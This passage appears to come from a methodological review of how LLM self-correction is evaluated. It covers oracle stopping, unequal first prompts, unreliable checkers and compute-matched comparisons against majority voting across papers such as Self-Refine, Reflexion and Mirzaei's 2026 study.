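Even a gain as large as the one from 75.8% to 89.7% may need very little reasoning. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. Suppose that, instead of asking the model for a revision, a program picks at random among the options not yet tried, and the label still decides when to stop. In the first round, the program has a one in four chance of finding the right option. If it fails, it has a one in three chance in the second. Together, the two rounds repair

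$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{2}$$

of the wrong answers. Since 24.2% of the answers were wrong at first, accuracy rises by 12.1 points to 87.9%. Huang and colleagues report the same figure for this baseline. Blind guessing would therefore have produced 12.1 of the 13.9 points that GPT-3.5 gained. For GPT-4, guessing would have done better than the model's own revisions, with 91.0% against 85.5%.

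With m options and k rounds, guessing corrects k/(m − 1) of the wrong answers. Four rounds therefore always bring a five-option test to 100%, and one round is enough for yes-or-no questions.

The same arithmetic applies to the original RCI results. On AQuA, a set of five-option algebra problems, Kim and colleagues reported a rise from 60.2% to 67.3% with oracle stopping. Guessing among the untried options with the same access to the labels, without reading the question, would have reached about 80%. It would also have beaten RCI on CommonSenseQA and on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions.

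Guessing is a poor baseline when the answer can be any number or any program. A better one is to have the model retry each question whose answer the label marks as wrong, without giving it a critique or its earlier attempt. If revision does no better than these fresh attempts, the critique has added nothing.

### Replacing the model's verdict with a reliable one

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) ran this kind of comparison on graph colouring, where each point in a network must be given one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Solutions are hard to find, but a short program can check one by looking at each connection.

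GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 small networks correctly on its first attempt. When it criticised and revised its own colourings for up to 15 rounds, only one final answer was right. It had produced a correct colouring for 40 of the networks at some point, but it never recognised one as correct. In 39 cases it claimed conflicts that did not exist and went on to give a wrong answer. In the other case, the correct colouring was the final answer only because the rounds had run out.

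If the checking program had ended each run at the first correct colouring, the same transcripts would have scored 40% instead of 1%.

Stechly and colleagues then let the program write the feedback as well. The score stayed near 40% whether the program reported only that the colouring was wrong, named one conflict, or listed them all. The score was also 40% when the model made fifteen independent attempts and the program picked out any correct one.

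GPT-4 did respond to the feedback, removing a real conflict 94% of the time when the program named one. But when the researchers falsely described a sound connection as a conflict, GPT-4 changed it just as often. It changed the connection named in the feedback without checking whether the complaint was true or whether the whole colouring had improved.

A follow-up paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), added three tasks and tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each kind. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of planning problem in disguised wording.

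| Task | First answer | Self-critique | Program reports only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks, while a reliable checker raised it on all of them. The score fell most where GPT-4 often rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, but only 24 of 155 correct Blocksworld plans.

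Blocksworld is an exception. Self-critique helped there, and naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues write that the amount of feedback made very little difference. That is true of the other three tasks, where the gaps are within what chance could produce on 100 problems, but not of Blocksworld. A plausible explanation is that a plan with one faulty move is often nearly right, so it helps to know where the fault is, whereas changing one colour in a network can easily create a new conflict elsewhere.

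### When a checker is legitimate

A result that depends on an outside verdict can still be valid. The colouring program applies the rules of the problem and has no stored solution, so it would work equally well on a network that nobody had ever coloured. The 40% is therefore a legitimate score for GPT-4 combined with the program, but not for GPT-4 correcting itself.

The test is whether someone with a new, unsolved problem could obtain the same signal. They could obtain compiler errors, results from unit tests that come with a programming task, or a proof checker's verdict, but not a comparison with the benchmark's answer. Kamoi and colleagues say that experiments with correct answers in the correction loop cannot settle any of their three research questions. Huang and colleagues, however, accept such results as an indication of what a perfect verifier would make possible, and they note that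 labels are unobjectionable when the answer is already known and the aim is to find the reasoning behind it.

One paper can contain both kinds of signal. In AlfWorld, a household text game, Reflexion's agent reflected on its approach when it had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. An agent could apply that rule anywhere. Reflexion completed 130 of 134 tasks this way, but over as many as 12 trials, and the researchers reset the game before each new one. The feedback is realistic, but outside the game an agent often can't start over, because it may have no way to undo deleting a file or sending an email.

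### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Even a legitimate checker can be wrong. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a proof it accepts establishes the intended theorem as long as the formal statement captures that theorem. Unit tests are weaker because they try a program on a limited set of inputs, so a wrong program can pass, which is called a false positive.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes a checker. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker, then scored the passing programs on much larger test suites. One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

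If each attempt at a task is right with probability c, and wrong but passing with probability w, the chance that a passing program is right is

$$\frac{c}{c+w}$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression. More attempts raise the chance that at least one program passes, but they do not make a passing program more likely to be correct.

More attempts can make the overall outcome worse across a whole benchmark. For example, a benchmark could have 50 easy tasks, on which each attempt is right 60% of the time and the tests catch every error, and 50 hard tasks, on which each attempt is right 2% of the time and is wrong but passes the tests 4% of the time. A wrong program might also do four times as much harm as a right one does good.

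| Attempts allowed per task | Programs that pass | Passing and right | Passing but wrong | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 31 | 2 | +23 |
| 2 | 48 | 44 | 4 | +28 |
| 5 | 63 | 54 | 9 | +18 |
| 50 | 98 | 66 | 32 | −61 |

The score on the visible tests rises to 98, but a third of the accepted programs are wrong. The easy tasks are finished after a few attempts, so nearly all later passes come from the hard tasks, where two out of three passes are false. In this example, stopping after two attempts would be best, even if further attempts took no time or compute.

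Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. With the same four-to-one ratio of harm to benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. Weaker models also produced false positives at higher rates, so in many cases they could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

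A few tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect, and for some models the false positive rate rose only slowly with more attempts. Still, a researcher who used the original tests both to select programs and to score them would have missed the problem.

People wrote the tests in that study. When a model writes its own tests, it may overlook the same case in both the program and the tests. In Reflexion's programming experiments, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests on HumanEval were wrong, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues use this difference to explain why Reflexion beat GPT-4 alone on HumanEval but lost to it on MBPP.

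Tests written by the model can also reject correct programs. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own tests, 59% were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider this error less harmful than passing a wrong program, because the agent may identify the test as faulty and keep its program, whereas a false pass ends the process immediately.

Imperfect tests can still be better than none. On 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, which Shinn and colleagues attributed to harmful edits by an agent that could not tell when to stop. Tests without written reflections left the score at 60%, and the two together raised it to 68%. Each change is only four problems, but the loss without tests fits what Huang and colleagues found when they removed the labels.

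## Give the first attempt the same instructions and tools

Revision can also look better than it is when its prompt describes the task more fully than the first prompt did. Suppose the first prompt asks for a summary of a report, and the feedback prompt asks whether the summary includes every date. If the revised summary has more dates, the model may have noticed an omission, or it may have followed an instruction that the first prompt left out. To distinguish these explanations, the test also needs a first prompt that asks for every date.

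Kamoi and colleagues call a self-correction set-up fair if it starts from the best possible initial response, produced with the benefit of any fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) that the revision stage gets. Otherwise they call the set-up unfair, even if it is practical and works well.

### A prompt that left out the main requirement

The clearest example is CommonGen-Hard, a writing task from the Self-Refine paper. The model gets a list of 20 to 30 words and must use all of them in a coherent text, and the score is the percentage it uses. ChatGPT's score rose from 44.0 to 67.0 with revision. Madaan and colleagues suggested that the gain was large because a model has many chances to miss a word on its first attempt and can add it later.

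Huang and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the prompts. The first prompt contained ten worked examples, including lists of five words each followed by one sentence, but no clear instruction to use every word. The feedback prompt implied this requirement with a question about which words were missing. In one case that Huang and colleagues reproduce, the model was given 30 words and wrote a single sentence containing 16 of them, in line with the one-sentence examples.

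They then added one instruction: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts." They describe this prompt as casually written. Given the same 30 words, the model now wrote a paragraph that included 29 of them.

| First prompt | First answer (1 call) | After revision (7 calls) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0 | 67.0 | +23.0 |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 | +8.1 |
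| Rewritten | 81.8 | 75.1 | −6.7 |

The last two rows use the same version of GPT-3.5. A single call with the rewritten prompt beat the original procedure by more than 20 points, and adding revision then lowered the score.

The rewritten prompt also asked for a paragraph, which has room for more words than a sentence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "all". This matters little for the claim about self-correction, since anyone could have put both instructions in the first prompt. It would matter if the task required a single sentence.

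In the original results, GPT-4 scored only 15.0 on its first attempt, well below the 28.0 of the older GPT-3.5. When a stronger model does worse, the prompt may not match what the score measures. GPT-4 may have scored lower because it followed the short examples more closely.

### Prompts that asked for the wrong thing

Two other Self-Refine tasks had first prompts that worked against the goal. In the dialogue task, the model had to continue a conversation, and the judges preferred engaging replies. Kamoi and colleagues show that the first prompt asked, among other things, for a response that "is not interesting" and does not encourage further conversation. The feedback prompt then told the model to score the reply on how interesting and engaging it was. GPT-4 made its largest gain, 49.2 points, on this task.

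In the sentiment task, the model had to rewrite a positive review as a negative one or the reverse. When the target was negative, the worked examples for the first attempt included some that only changed a very positive review to a positive one, or a positive one to neutral. The revision examples all turned positive reviews into very negative ones, and the sample feedback called for extremely negative words. GPT-4's score rose from 3.8 to 36.2 after revision.

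Madaan and colleagues ran two checks, but neither rules out this criticism. In the first, they removed the feedback, and ChatGPT's score on the sentiment task fell from 43.2 to zero. The feedback also contained the clearest statement of the goal, so removing it took away instructions as well as critique. In the second, they compared each revised answer with four fresh first attempts, and human judges still preferred the revision. All four attempts used the first-attempt prompt, so they would share any fault in it.

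The gains across the seven tasks fit the same explanation. Madaan and colleagues reused prompts from earlier work where they could, and name mathematics and code optimisation as examples. The gains on those two tasks ranged from zero to 8.7 points, while every gain on the other five was at least 9.0. This pattern is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in other ways and errors in mathematics are hard to spot. An auditor could test the explanation by rewriting the first prompts for the other five tasks.

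The results do show that GPT-4 could improve a dull reply when its prompt explained what makes a reply good. This is useful to someone who already has a poor draft.

### The same problem with newer models

Better models don't remove the problem, because it comes from how the comparison is designed. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. When models revised their answers without seeing the checklist, pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points over five turns. This comparison is fair because the models had the same information throughout.

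In a further experiment, two models received the full checklist from the second turn onwards:

| Model | First answer | One revision, no checklist | One revision, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 30.7% | 70.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The models also may not have known what the graders wanted until they saw the checklist. Putting the checklist in the first prompt would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper's main results don't include that condition. If Gemini passed about 70% of the problems on its first attempt with the checklist, revision would have added almost nothing.

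Even that run would not show what a model can do unaided. For most problems, other models drafted the checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers then edited it. The criteria may therefore reveal part of the solution, which makes the checklist partly an oracle label.

### Tools and training that only the revision gets

A missing tool can weaken the first attempt as much as a missing instruction can. In *RARR*, for example, only the revision stage can search the web. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) judge the edited text on attribution (how well sources support it) and preservation (how much of the original survives). These are sensible measures for an editing tool, which has to work on whatever text it is given.

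These results don't show that a model with web access should answer first and search afterwards. Kamoi and colleagues contrast the method with CRITIC, which on a set of Wikipedia questions searched both before the first answer and during feedback. If revision still helps then, the gain can't come only from having a search engine.

Training can be unequal too. Kamoi and colleagues object that in a 2023 method by Welleck and colleagues, the model that corrected answers had received stronger fine-tuning than the model that wrote them. Such a corrector may have learned to solve the problems better, even without a draft. One check is to give the first model the same training. Another is to replace the draft with an empty one or an answer to a different question. If the corrector does just as well, it isn't using the draft. SelFee, another 2023 method, is fairer because it trained one model to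 write, criticise and revise answers. Welleck and colleagues' results can still show that a trained corrector is a good use of training, provided that the alternatives get a similar amount.

Low baselines also occur outside research on self-correction. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a replication of seven reinforcement-learning papers whose reported gains depended on understated scores for the models before that training.

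### When the first prompt does not ask for harmless answers

A similar problem arises in safety research. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Anthropic in which a model revises its harmful replies, and the revisions become training data. The first replies come from a model trained only to be helpful, in response to prompts designed to provoke harmful output. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify how its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal, and prompted again to rewrite it without the harmful content. The revised reply advises against the break-in.

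The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Over four revisions, harmlessness scores kept rising while helpfulness scores fell. But Kamoi and colleagues point out that nobody had asked for a harmless reply the first time. The model may have been able to write one without revision.

One of the paper's own experiments suggests that much of the improvement came from the instruction to be harmless. Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a harmless rewrite. Smaller models did worse without the critique, but large models showed no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally still less harmful than its first replies. Finding specific faults in the first reply was evidently not essential. Giving the model the same principles before it answered would test whether the first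 reply was needed at all.

Bai and colleagues trained a new model on the revisions, and people who compared its replies with those of the helpful-only model found the new model more harmless. That training result holds regardless of why the revisions were better than the first replies. But a developer who wants to use self-critique as a safeguard in a live product needs to know whether it works better than putting the same principles in the original prompt.

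Self-correction may well do better in some cases than a first attempt given the same instructions. Huang and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to reasoning and note that models can judge whether a reply is inappropriate more reliably than whether a calculation is right. A model might also forget a general rule while writing and remember it when rereading the reply. Testing either possibility requires a comparison with a first attempt whose instructions included the rule.

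### How to rerun the comparison

An auditor with access to the prompts can usually fix the baseline in a few steps:

1. Put all the prompts side by side, including their worked examples, and mark everything that appears only in the feedback or revision prompts. This includes scoring criteria, length limits and permission to reason step by step.
2. Move all of it into the first prompt. Replace any example that shows a different task or a bad answer.
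3. Give the first attempt every tool that could help before a draft exists, and the same fine-tuning.
4. Tune both prompts on separate development questions, trying about as many versions of one as of the other.
5. Run the old and new first prompts, each with and without revision.

Step 1 can reveal problems unrelated to the wording of the task. For example, Stav and colleagues limited first answers in their multiple-choice tests to a single letter.

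The fourth step follows the advice of Huang and colleagues to put equal effort into the first prompt and the revision prompt. Effort is hard to measure, but researchers can log the number of versions they try of each prompt as a reasonable proxy. If a team tries 20 revision prompts but only one first prompt, the best of the 20 will look good partly by luck.

The fifth step gives four scores, which for CommonGen-Hard were 53.0, 61.1, 81.8 and 75.1. The 28.8-point gap between the first and third scores measures the effect of better instructions without any revision. The change from the third score to the fourth measures what revision adds to a good first attempt. A positive change supports the claim that the model can correct itself. If the change is zero or negative, the original gain probably came from the instructions, though the revision prompts may also need adapting to the new drafts.

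### Requirements that only appear after a draft

One objection is that people often don't know what they want until they see a draft. Madaan and colleagues motivate their method with the example of someone who writes "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, notices that it sounds rude and makes it more polite. Lee and colleagues found that about 10% of user queries in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for some kind of refinement.

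The objection holds for some requirements. A client may realise that a web page needs a search box only after seeing the page. A draft can also produce information that was hard to get earlier, as when a factual claim in an answer suggests what to search for. Kamoi and colleagues list such tasks among those suited to self-correction with outside information. It would be wrong to require the first prompt to contain everything in these cases.

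The email is a weaker example, because the writer could have asked for a polite message from the start. Benchmark tasks are weaker still, because the researchers write the scoring rules before any model produces a draft. A requirement that comes up for most drafts, such as using more of the listed words, belongs in the first prompt, while feedback that depends on what a particular draft contains is a legitimate part of revision.

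Some requirements might also be easier to meet one at a time than all at once. A model with 30 rules in its prompt may break several and then correct those mistakes during revision. If so, revision will produce a real gain in the rerun, even though the first prompt includes every rule.

When a requirement arrives late, the model can either revise its draft or start again with the complete instructions. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites evidence that models can rely too heavily on their earlier answers when users reveal instructions gradually, so it treats the conversation's history as something that affects revision. Comparing the revised draft with a fresh attempt would show whether the old draft helps or hinders revision.

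### Critics need good prompts too

A weak revision prompt can make self-correction look useless, just as a weak first prompt can make it look effective. Kamoi and colleagues' checklist for negative results requires researchers to use strong correction prompts and to say explicitly if they left out tools that would be available in real use.

The fall from 81.8 to 75.1 on CommonGen-Hard is open to this criticism. Huang and colleagues rewrote the first prompt but kept the revision prompts that Madaan and colleagues had designed for a different kind of draft. This revision procedure made good paragraphs worse, but one adapted to paragraphs, or a short program that lists the missing words, might have improved them.

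Huang and colleagues tested three feedback prompts on reasoning tasks. After one round, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 91.5% to 88.0%, 90.0% and 91.0%, and the smallest of these losses is a single question. For Llama 2, the prompt that did the least harm on GSM8K did the most on CommonSenseQA, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 24.0%. None of the prompts helped, but three is a small sample, and the best wording for one task may be the worst for another. The five prompts that Zhang compared also all lowered average accuracy, but only on BoolQ. These results support the claim that the tested prompts failed, but not the broader claim that models cannot correct themselves.

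Kamoi and colleagues suggest that critics could strengthen feedback prompts with detailed evaluation criteria written by people. The first prompt would then need the same criteria, or the revision would again benefit from instructions that the first attempt lacked.

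## Compare with repeated sampling at equal cost

Even when the first prompt is fair, revision usually uses more compute than the single answer it is compared with. An initial answer followed by three rounds of critique and rewriting takes seven model calls. A model that answers the question seven times without any critique will often do better than one that answers once. A gain over a single answer therefore doesn't show that the critique helped.

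### Why more attempts raise accuracy

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, explain the benefit of voting with a simple model. Suppose each attempt at a question is right with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number n of attempts, the chance that more than half are right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If p is 60%, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three attempts and 73.3% with nine, and this approaches 100% as n grows. If p is 40%, it falls to 35.2% with three attempts and 26.7% with nine. Real votes are often right more often than the formula predicts, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over a dozen different numbers, the right answer will usually win the vote.

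If tests can check the answers, no vote is necessary, because the model can keep trying until something passes. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, cite AlphaCode, a programming system that solved close to none of its problems at first, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. (A problem counted as solved if any of the ten top-ranked programs was correct.)

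### Matching the budgets

An auditor needs to know what the same tokens would have achieved as independent attempts. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, sets out a procedure that takes one extra batch of answers per benchmark:

1. Run the method on every question and count all the tokens the model generates, including critiques, reflections and debate messages that never appear in the final answer. The average per question is the method's cost.
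2. Have the same model answer each question several times independently. Mirzaei collected a pool of 16 answers per question.
3. Draw N answers from the pool, take a majority vote, and record both the result and the tokens those N answers used. Mirzaei repeated this 200 times for each of eight values of N between one and 16, which gives a curve of accuracy against cost.
4. Find the point on the curve that matches the method's own cost, using a straight line between two values of N if necessary.
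5. Subtract the vote's accuracy from the method's, question by question.

Reusing the pool is valid because N answers drawn at random from 16 independent ones behave like N new ones. The straight line in step 4 slightly favours the method under test because the true curve flattens as it rises, which puts it a little above the line.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Mirzaei ran Self-Refine with three rounds of critique on 150 GSM8K problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model:

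| Procedure | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 297 | 70.1% |
| Self-Refine | 1,784 | 72.0% |
| Majority vote at Self-Refine's cost (about six answers) | 1,784 | 78.3% |
| Majority vote among 16 answers | 4,749 | 80.9% |

Self-Refine scored 1.9 points higher than one sampled answer but 6.3 points lower than the vote. Even the 1.9-point gain probably did not come from the critique. Self-Refine ran at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, while the sampled answers used some randomness. A single answer at temperature zero also scored 72.0%, using 292 tokens. In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark that Mirzaei tested, Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single temperature-zero answer but used roughly five to six times as many tokens.

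### Calls, tokens, money and delay

"Equal cost" can mean several things, and each measure leaves something out.

| Measure | What it leaves out | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | The length of each call | Favours whichever method makes longer calls |
| Output tokens | The cost of rereading drafts and critiques | Favours revision and debate |
| Input plus output tokens | The difference in price between the two | Favours voting, which rereads only the question |
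| Money | Nothing the buyer pays for, but prices change | Favours voting, especially if the provider charges once for a shared prompt |
| Delay | The total amount of computation | Favours voting if many attempts can run at once |

On GSM8K, Self-Refine's seven calls produced about as much text as six single answers with the 1.5B model, and about as much as five with the 7B model. Matching the number of calls instead of the amount of text would therefore have given the vote one or two extra samples.

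Mirzaei measured compute by output tokens, which favors methods that reread their own work more than any other measure does. Mirzaei also calculated input tokens for Best-of-N, in which the model reads eight of its own solutions and picks one. Best-of-N used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Including input tokens widened Best-of-N's largest loss from 14.1 points to 16.8.

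Delay depends on the hardware as well as the method. If 16 attempts can run in parallel, a vote takes about as long as its slowest attempt, while each round of revision has to wait for the previous one. With fewer parallel slots, some of the vote's attempts have to wait too. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with a method that mixes revision and fresh attempts on a set of competition problems. With equal computation, the two were equally accurate, but the mixed method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question and voting took 176.5. Under an equal limit on delay, they again had the same accuracy, but voting used less than half the computation. Which method is more efficient therefore depends on whether computation or delay is held equal.

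Kapoor and colleagues recommend that companies choosing a product compare actual prices. They prefer measuring computation for research into what makes a method work, because prices fall over time and differ between providers.

Two methods with the same token limit don't necessarily use the same number of tokens. In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 questions about financial reports. One system made a single call. The other planned its searches, wrote an answer, and ran it through a checker that couldn't see the correct answers. Each input token counted as about a sixth of an output token, in line with their prices. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the second system used up its budget on planning and got one question right, while the single call scored 18%. At 1,500 tokens the second system led by 24% to 20.6%, and at 42,000 by about 44% to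 40%.

This result does not show that revision beats sampling. The 1,500-token version could not make repairs, so its lead must have come from planning and retrieval. At the higher limits, the single-call system could use its spare budget only to read more of the reports, not to generate a second answer. A vote among several single calls would have been a stronger baseline.

### Gains that disappeared in earlier comparisons

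Multi-agent debate was one of the first methods to fail this test. Du and colleagues compared a two-round debate among three copies of a model, which takes nine responses, with a majority vote among three responses. Huang and colleagues reran the debate with the same prompts on the full GSM8K test set, using GPT-3.5, and gave the vote as many responses as the debate. A single response scored 76.7%.

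| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate looks slightly better than the three-response vote, but it is 5.2 points worse than a nine-response vote. The second round of debate added nothing, while three more independent answers added almost three points.

One reason, Wang and colleagues suggest, is that the copies in a debate read one another's work, so a shared mistake could spread. Independent samples don't influence one another. In their runs, the answers became less varied with each round of debate. They also compared several methods with voting under a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, and voting matched or beat debate and Reflexion on all five question sets. However, each set had only 100 questions, and they reported no margins of error.

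They also found an exception in Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores partial solutions and has the model discard unpromising ones. It beat voting by a wide margin when GPT-4 played the Game of 24, solving 76% of 100 puzzles for about $160, or 72% for about $34 when the cheaper GPT-3.5 judged the partial solutions. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, it did worse than voting. A plausible explanation is that the puzzle lets a model reject a bad start before generating the rest, but this works only if the model judges partial solutions well enough. When the researchers replaced the judge with random choices, performance fell steeply.

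Programming allows a different baseline, since tests can identify a correct program without a vote. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones. Both approaches could use the full set of tests. On 300 programming problems from the APPS collection, GPT-4's result depended on the split between first drafts and repairs. Ten first drafts with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh programs, while two first drafts with ten repairs each succeeded 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh programs. Extra first drafts evidently helped more than extra repairs of each draft.

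Those ratios favour repair because they count programs but not the text of the feedback, though Olausson and colleagues found the same overall trends when they counted tokens. Better feedback raised the share of attempts GPT-4 repaired from 33.3% with its own explanations of what was wrong to 52.6% with explanations written by human programmers. Of GPT-4's explanations, 32 of 80 were clearly inaccurate, compared with seven of 80 from the humans.

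Simple retries also did well against elaborate coding agents. Kapoor and colleagues ran several agents five times each on the 164 HumanEval problems, all with GPT-4:

| Procedure | Accuracy | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, which searches through alternative programs | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB, which debugs a program by tracing how it runs | 93.3% | $6.36 |
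| Up to five identical attempts | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Up to five attempts with increasing randomness | 93.2% | $2.45 |

The retries stopped as soon as a program passed the problem's example tests. LDB matched the best retry strategy's score at more than twice the price, while LATS scored lower and cost over 50 times as much. Reflexion and LATS also generated their own tests, so faulty tests may account for some of their disadvantage. HumanEval was also too easy to leave much room for improvement, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that reflection or debugging might help on harder tasks.

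With newer models, spending more still doesn't always improve accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists results on SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, with one plain prompt per problem, solved 9.2% for $1.74. An agent built on o3, with access to tools, also solved 9.2%, for $111.11. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would rank the two equally. The models differ, so the agent setup doesn't explain the whole difference in cost, and 9.2% is only six problems.

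### Thirty-six comparisons at matched cost

Mirzaei's July 2026 study is the most thorough test of self-correction against voting so far. It covers Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. It tests seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons across the two datasets. No method had access to the correct answers.

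No method was significantly better than a majority vote at the same cost, and methods were significantly worse in ten comparisons, after a correction for testing several methods at once. All ten involved methods in which the model inspects its own output. Three used Self-Refine, three used Best-of-N, and four used a version of Reflexion that always retries. Only two of the ten differences remain significant under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The 6.3-point loss in the Self-Refine example is not among the ten.

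The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of the vote, in percentage points. The differences are more consistent in direction than in statistical significance.

| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Reflexion, forced to retry | Best-of-N, model picks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7 | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −4.9 | −2.3 |
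| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1 | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.6 | Not tested |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −10.1 | −2.4 | Not tested |

The MATH-500 figures are less reliable than those for GSM8K, where every response was readable. Mirzaei limited each call to 1,024 tokens, which cut off many long MATH-500 solutions before the final answer. Methods that rely on one answer lost ten per cent or more of their answers this way, while methods that sample several lost very few. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 questions on which every method gave a readable answer, Best-of-N on the 7B model went from 2.4 points behind the vote to a significant lead of 2.7 points. Those questions were easier than average, so this analysis isn't clearly better than the main one, but the finding of "none significantly better" depends partly on how the study handled unfinished answers.

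### Choosing an answer or counting votes

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test, because the model's choice and a majority vote can use the same eight answers. Only the last step differs.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Majority vote | Questions on which they disagree | When exactly one is right, share won by the model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 | 12.5% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 | 21.4% |
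| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 | 20.0% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 | 9.5% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 | 3.6% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 | 33.3% |

Counting was better by 5.3 to 17.3 points on the smaller models. On the 7B model the gap narrowed to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the problem on the smallest model was that it picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time.

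Mirzaei attributes the narrowing mainly to the larger model agreeing with the vote more often. When the two disagreed and one was right, it was still usually the vote. A model would have to be right in more than half of these cases to outperform voting. However, the 7B figures come from very few questions, and the model's share of these cases rose from 3.6% to 33.3% on MATH-500, so larger models might exceed half.

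### When the revision step never runs

The logs showed that ordinary Reflexion never retried a question on the 1.5B model, although it seemed to be one of the better methods there. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K with 323 tokens per question, 3.9 points above the matched baseline. The method prompts the model to check whether its answer is correct and reflects only if the response is no. The response was yes for the first answer to all 300 questions across the two benchmarks, so the method in effect answered each question once and added a short check.

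The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions, so the same code was in effect a different procedure on each model. A differently worded check might have led the smallest model to retry more often. Mirzaei argues that any study of a self-triggering method should report how often the method was triggered. Without that figure, a reader could easily have attributed a score to reflection when reflection had played no part in it.

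### How far the result reaches

Mirzaei tested models from only one family, all far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and only on mathematics tasks. The study used one set of prompts per method, with settings fixed in advance. Its results are not evidence about frontier models working as agents, for example on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. They also do not contradict the large gains that Stav and colleagues found on logic puzzles but did not compare with sampling.

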